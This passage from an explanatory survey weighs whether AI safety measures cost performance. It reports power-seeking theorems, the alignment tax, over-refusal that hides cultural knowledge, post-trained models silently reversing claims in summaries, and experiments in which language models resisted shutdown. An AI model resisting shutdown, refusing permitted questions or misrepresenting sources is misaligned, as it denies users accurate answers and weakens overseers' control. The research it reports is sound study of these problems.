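| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2⅔ |

Carrying on is optimal in four of the six arrangements. If there were a thousand places to stay instead of two, and each end state had a different reward, shutdown would be optimal in only one in every 1,001 arrangements.

The general theorem compares two actions, a and b, each leading to a separate region that the agent can reach only through that action. If the region after a contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do after b, then at least as many relabellings of any reward function make a optimal as make b optimal. The proof pairs each relabelling where b is strictly better with a different one where a is strictly better, by swapping the rewards of b's region with those of its copy. In the table, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2.

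A related result is that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend not to stay forever in any given state. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so in those models most relabellings of the reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average reward an optimal agent can get from it over many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for starting there. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of ½, and a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of ⅔. But gaining power is not always optimal. They give an example in which the action that leads to more power is a detour under most reward functions.

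### Why this average is not neutral

The six arrangements in the table are closed under permutation and have equal weight. If the agent had to choose an end state without knowing any rewards, conservation would hold, and shutdown, A and B would each have an average reward of 2.

In the theorem, however, the agent's policy is optimal for a known reward function. Relabelling moves the rewards between states but leaves the paths unchanged, so shutdown always leads to one end state, while carrying on can lead to either of two, A or B. A search in Wolpert and Macready's theorem can try any remaining option next, but an agent that has shut down can no longer reach A or B.

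A bias towards shutdown therefore loses points on average here. Compared with carrying on and choosing the better place, always shutting down loses one or two points in four arrangements and gains one point in the other two, for an average loss of two thirds of a point. The loss comes from closing off options, and the theorem applies equally to a harmless action that closes off as many.

### Whether trained agents would avoid shutdown

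Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a designer could reverse the result by adding states. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of states where it only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most relabellings make entering it optimal. In the example above, if three such states replaced shutdown, the highest reward would be in Dreamland 60% of the time.

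Thorstad argues that this leaves two replies. One is to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which provides an easy way to keep them harmless. The other is to say that a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states alike, which means no longer relying on the count. Either way, the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Thorstad also argues that relabellings are weak evidence about how a particular agent will behave, because the agent pursues its own goal and not a relabelled version of it. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down. To predict that trained agents will resist shutdown, one has to argue that training could easily have given them one of the other goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who rewards an agent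 for accepting shutdown deliberately chooses one of the less common arrangements of rewards.

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies, but they caution that trained policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize.

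Later work narrows this gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to some policies that are not optimal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The argument is strongest when training contains nothing about shutdown, because the training rewards then do not determine the value of shutdown.

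*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticizes theorems about power-seeking for assuming that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards over time, but defends the idea that power is useful for many goals. It suggests that such theorems will predict behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Even if the prediction is correct, the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it would take control from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Power in their sense is a better position from which to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad adds that an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity.

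### Many values at once

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses "no free lunch" to describe the overhead of reaching agreement on many values. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and private information, and the agents exchange messages. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' estimates of its value differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

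Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With 10 objectives, 5 agents and an ε of 0.01, the expression comes to about 1,700 if the logarithm is in base 2, and with 1,000 objectives it comes to about 170,000. The actual number of bits may differ by a constant factor.

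A stronger bound applies to a class of methods in which each bit of a message can change beliefs only so much, and the agents first establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way. It is

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of possible states of the world for the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion possible states.

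Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with a number of messages at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

where D is now the number of states for the largest task. This is far above the general minimum, so the true cost of agreement for the best possible method remains uncertain.

Nayebi concludes from these results that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small number of them. The general minimum alone does not establish intractability, because it grows only in proportion to the number of values. The task becomes intractable if that number, or the number of states, is enormous. The bounds also describe the worst case, and real values may overlap enough to make agreement easier.

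Nayebi's bounds imply that adding a safety objective to a list may require more communication, but not that the resulting system will be less useful or perform worse on other problems. The bounds come from certain difficult cases rather than an average over all cases.

Nayebi's analysis of limited samples bears more directly on safety. When there are many possible states, the samples can miss rare ones, and an AI system can exploit mistakes in its objective that appear only in those states. For example, if a dangerous state has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of including it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on situations that matter for safety.

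### Where each cost comes from

Of these results, only Prach and Lampert's uses conservation in its proof, and each cost shrinks or disappears under certain conditions:

| Result | What safety costs | Source of the cost | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Standard accuracy | An attacker can make one class look like the other | Classes more than twice the attack size apart |
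| Prach and Lampert | Training data | The features that survive an attack follow no pattern | A learnable pattern in those features |
| Scrivens | Safe improvements that the gate rejects | Safe and unsafe changes look alike to the gate | Proofs that a change is safe |
| Turner and colleagues | Reward lost by shutting down | Shutdown closes off other states | A goal that rewards accepting shutdown |
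| Nayebi | Communication | Many agents have to agree on many objectives | Fewer objectives or fewer agents |

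## Measured costs of safety training

The theorems on robustness and power-seeking show that, under particular assumptions, a safety measure can reduce performance. Only experiments can show whether safety training makes real systems less useful. Researchers have measured this effect in language models and in agents in small simulated worlds.

### The alignment tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* gives this formula for the alignment tax:

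tax = Φ(θ₀; D) − Φ(θ₁; D)

Here θ₀ is the model before safety training, θ₁ is the same model afterward, D is a set of general tests, and Φ is the score on those tests. A model that scores 60% before safety training and 55% afterward has a tax of five percentage points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

The result depends on the choice of D. In an average over several tests, a gain on one can mask a large loss on another, and tasks that no test covers don't count. The tax also doesn't measure how much safer the model became, so a five-point tax could accompany a large improvement in safety or none.

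Small drops in benchmark scores after safety training may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the leading models well. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of one or two points is little evidence of a real loss in performance.

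The formula also does not explain why a score fell. The model may have forgotten a skill, may refuse to use a skill it still has, or may produce a narrower range of answers. The cause matters for the argument from conservation. If two training methods make a model equally safe but one leaves it with a higher score on the same tests, the other method's extra loss was avoidable, so conservation did not force it. A loss that nobody has yet removed does not show that conservation forced it, because the loss may still come from a poor method.

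Early results suggested that the effect of safety training on performance depends on the training method and the model's size. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT on human feedback and found that its performance fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in greatly reduced these losses. Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on many tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples.

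### Reasoning models

More recent work has found large losses in *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared a set of examples that gave a short, fixed thought and then a direct refusal with a set that contained long chains of reasoning, drawn from a collection called SafeChain. They then tested the models on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful requests.

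The results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, were:

| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by about 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on the long examples lowered accuracy by about seven points but removed only half of the harmful answers.

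The second row of the table shows the opposite loss, with reasoning training that was not meant to affect safety more than tripling the share of harmful answers. Each stage of training undid part of what an earlier stage had achieved, which suggests that the losses come from forgetting and are not specific to safety training.

Results from the other two models show that the loss of reasoning ability is not proportional to the gain in safety, and that a model can lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek32B's score fell only one point after training with the long examples, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B's score fell eight points after training with the same examples, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

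Huang and colleagues tested only one training method and two sets of examples, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They also suggest that safety examples that resemble the model's own output may do less damage. The long examples came from a larger relative of DeepSeek32B, the model that lost the least performance.

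Several groups have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. That result is hard to reconcile with the large loss from training on short refusals, unless the damage came from repeating one fixed thought rather than from its brevity. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to improve safety without lowering general ability. It first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that pass automatic checks.

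### Forgetting and how to reduce it

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a direct remedy for forgetting. Each step of training changes a model's parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on the current examples. This direction is the (negative) *gradient*. During safety training, part of the change may also increase errors on general tasks. The method, called orthogonal gradient projection, removes that part:

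1. Take about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Calculate the directions in which changing the parameters would most affect the model's errors on each set.
3. Subtract from each safety update whatever lies along those directions.
4. Recalculate the directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

The safety gradient g becomes g − Σ ⟨g, u⟩ u, where the vectors u are perpendicular to each other, have length one, and span the directions from step 2. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its errors on general tasks depend only on the first. A safety update of (3, 4) then becomes (0, 4), which still improves safety but doesn't change the first parameter. With real models this protection is approximate, because it is exact only for very small steps.

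The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two small models that had already been through their developers' own post-training. The tax here is therefore the cost of an additional round of safety training. That round had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Averaging the published scores on four safety tests and six general tests gives these results for Qwen:

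| Training | Average safety score | Average general score | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| With general examples mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 2.9 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

Projection removed more than 60% of the performance loss from ordinary safety training and kept almost all of the safety gain. Mixing in general examples, much like the 2022 remedy, also reduced the loss but lost much of the safety. For Llama, projection cut the loss from 6.3 to 1.4 points, while the average safety score stayed at about 80. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable in both models.

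Projection traded part of the performance loss for longer training, which went from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in a comparison of fine-tuning runs. It also protects only the abilities that the chosen examples represent. Qwen lost more accuracy on factual questions when projection used only helpfulness examples than when it also used a second set.

The same experiments show how a summary figure can mislead. The paper's main summary measure, "average gain", is the mean percentage change across all ten tests. Ordinary safety training of Qwen produced an average gain of 34%, even though all six general scores fell. One safety score rose by 311%, from 16.0 to 65.8, which accounts for 31 of the 34 percentage points. The paper advises readers to look at the individual scores.

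### Adding the bias before post-training

Forgetting should matter less if a model learns safe behavior along with its other knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a supervisor or avoiding shutdown.

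The model without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. Many of the documents described situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions with no matching documents. The difference remained after ordinary post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model without the documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with them.

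After post-training, the average score on seven general benchmarks was 49% without the documents and 45% with them. With the documents, scores were 11 points lower on both an easy science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning, but unchanged on a test of following instructions.

Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining halved the loss in benchmark performance, with an average score of 47%. Most of the safety benefit remained in one such version, which added the documents in the final 1% of training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

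Even the remaining two-point drop may not come from making the model safer. The developers of the original training text had tuned it to do well on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, which was too long for the researchers to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. The benefits were also limited, since the added documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

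### Answers that a model withholds

A model may score worse after safety training because it declines to answer, even though it still has the knowledge. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 26 models in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked each model 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, and compared its answers with those of the people surveyed. Twenty-nine of the questions were about topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

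Accuracy is one minus the gap between the model's answer and the survey average, with the gap taken as a fraction of the scale's range. If people average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2.5, the gap is 0.6 out of a possible 3, or 0.2, so the accuracy is 0.8.

OLMo-32B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, gives the clearest result. Over three stages of post-training, the share of sensitive questions it refused rose from 9% to 19% and then to 36%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. If every refusal were counted as an error, the model would appear to have a growing loss of knowledge, even though scoring only the answers it gave would show no loss.

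When a model refused to answer, the researchers also measured the probability it gave to each point on the answer scale, to see what it would have said. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. The difference is small, and it did not reappear in the averages when the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions. But it makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the refusals. In another experiment, strengthening or weakening one direction in a model's internal activity moved its refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100%, and weakening it made the model give the answer it had withheld.

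Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean the gap between a model's refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, rather than a before-and-after difference. The gap averaged 11.5 points among the models with full post-training, and it did not depend noticeably on model size. GPT-5 had a gap near zero and the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, so a model can answer accurately without a large gap. Users can get some of the refused answers by asking how an average person in the country would respond, but the model then understates how much people there disagree.

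### Sources that a model alters

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a loss that is less visible than a refusal, in which a model asked to summarize a document changes what the document says. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One document in each pair made a claim that models tend to accept, and the other contradicted it. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may add a separate warning that the claim is false.

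All the post-trained models tested were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The problem grew most during DPO. On safety-related topics, Tulu-3 70B summarized 91% of the conflicting documents faithfully before DPO and 36% afterward. The share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without indicating the change rose from 6% to 47%.

General benchmarks would miss this loss because few ask a model to report a claim that it rejects. The proposed cause is that faithful summaries of harmful claims are labeled as the worse answer in the preference data, and the model overgeneralizes from those labels. Safety examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap still reached about 20 points in a training run without any safety data.

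Instructions to be faithful did not solve the problem, and a later stage of reinforcement learning only partly reversed it. But safety doesn't require altering the claim. Gemma-3 27B often reported it accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which warns the reader without misrepresenting the source.

### Which predictions improve and which get worse

Most studies of the alignment tax look for losses. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found both gains and losses, and a pattern in where each occurs. They compared the models in 120 pairs of open models on how well they predicted what people did in experiments. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version of it.

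The main data were 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks as they delay. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to convince a buyer over 20 rounds. The other games were price negotiations and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They measured how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people chose.

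They ran the same comparison on games with only one round and on choices between lotteries. After excluding pairs in which neither model predicted well or either model gave unusable output, they counted which member of each pair did better:

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
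| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, several rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Some of these differences were large, although counting wins can exaggerate small ones. In bargaining, the median lead in correlation was 0.22 among the smallest models and 0.36 among the largest. Base models still won five times as often when both models received identical plain text, so the question format does not explain the result.

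The reversal also occurred within single games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. Negotiation and persuasion followed the same pattern.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people act and how others think they should act. In a single round, people have no history to react to, and their choices fit textbook game theory fairly well. Over several rounds, they bluff, bear grudges and punish unfair offers. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, so it moves a model's predictions away from such behaviour. In the one-round games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the textbook solution, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models.

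A standard formula shows how this narrowing can happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The best policy under that penalty gives an answer x the probability

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for x, r(x) is the reward for x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 60% of people cooperate after an opponent cheats them and 40% retaliate, and that the base model predicts exactly this. If raters give cooperation a reward of 1 and retaliation a reward of 0, and β is 0.5, cooperation becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to retaliation. The new model predicts retaliation only 8% of the time. It has not lost the idea of retaliation, but it now gives too little weight to it.

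Shapira and colleagues argue that forgetting would have made the post-trained models worse everywhere. This is good evidence against a general loss of ability, though forgetting can also be selective. The comparison also covers all of post-training, including instruction and conversation training, so it does not isolate the effect of safety training.

This measurement looks the most like conservation, because the same change helps on some distributions and hurts on others. But the theorems require equal totals over all possible targets, and six collections of human decisions are a tiny, orderly sample of those, so the theorems don't imply that a gain in the first round must come with a loss in the second. For the best predictions, a researcher could use the post-trained model for first rounds and the base model for later ones, much as Goldblum and colleagues combined two image networks that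 suited different data sets. A single model that keeps both abilities may need a different training objective. Shapira and colleagues cite theoretical work on objectives that would preserve the full range of human preferences, but did not test one.

### Agents that avoid side effects

Agents can cause harm as a side effect of pursuing their goals. SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, tests for this. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells, and a separate score measures how much it disturbs other patterns.

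*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) trained agents with a penalty for actions that changed how well they could pursue another goal. That goal was a single randomly generated reward function, so nobody had to list the side effects to avoid. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with only a modest loss of performance. The penalty probably caused this loss, because it can discourage useful actions as well as harmful ones.

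### Agents that do not resist shutdown

An agent that can influence when it shuts down may keep itself running to earn more reward. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to be indifferent to how long they run. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training method reduces the reward for any running time that the agent keeps choosing, so the best strategy is to vary the running time at random and collect as many coins as possible each time.

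Thornley and colleagues measure two properties. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the running time,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent runs for l steps. With two possible running times, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in the same running time, averaged over the running times it chooses. The trained agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

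Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. According to a summary of the same title on the forum LessWrong, they also gave four language models an unfamiliar test in which the models could pay to influence when they shut down. Models trained with the method did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when influencing shutdown would have gained them little.

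Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usefulness measure leaves out the main loss of performance from this safety, so a high score doesn't show that the loss is small. The measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same time, so it doesn't count the coins an agent gives up by running for a shorter time. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects two, while a neutral agent delays it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, which is 25% less. The neutral agent's usefulness is still a perfect 1, because it collects every available coin in each kind of run.

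The loss grows with the value of the long run. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the ordinary agent 100. With two running times, the neutral agent loses at most half of the best possible total, but with ten equally likely running times it could lose up to 90%.

Unlike forgetting, this loss follows from the aim of making the agent neutral. The neutral agent knows how to collect the extra coins, and a better training method that kept it neutral would not recover them. An agent that gains by extending its own run can't take every such gain and also remain indifferent to how long it runs. As with the theorem on power-seeking, the loss comes from the value of staying active, not from an average over all problems. It arises only where the agent's actions affect how long it runs. If people alone decide when it stops, a neutral agent can do as well as any other.

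A different safety measure, such as an explicit instruction, might reduce performance less. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved mathematics problems and were told partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three resisted shutdown in at least 88% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions also explained how to comply.

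An instruction of this kind need not reduce the reward for a task that nobody wants to interrupt. But these tests involved harmless mathematics problems, and a model that resists because its instructions are ambiguous is easier to correct than one that resists to protect a goal. Thorstad considers the evidence for the second kind of resistance weak, and so doubts that neutrality is worth its drawbacks. Someone who expects future agents to ignore such instructions could accept the same measurements and still choose neutrality.
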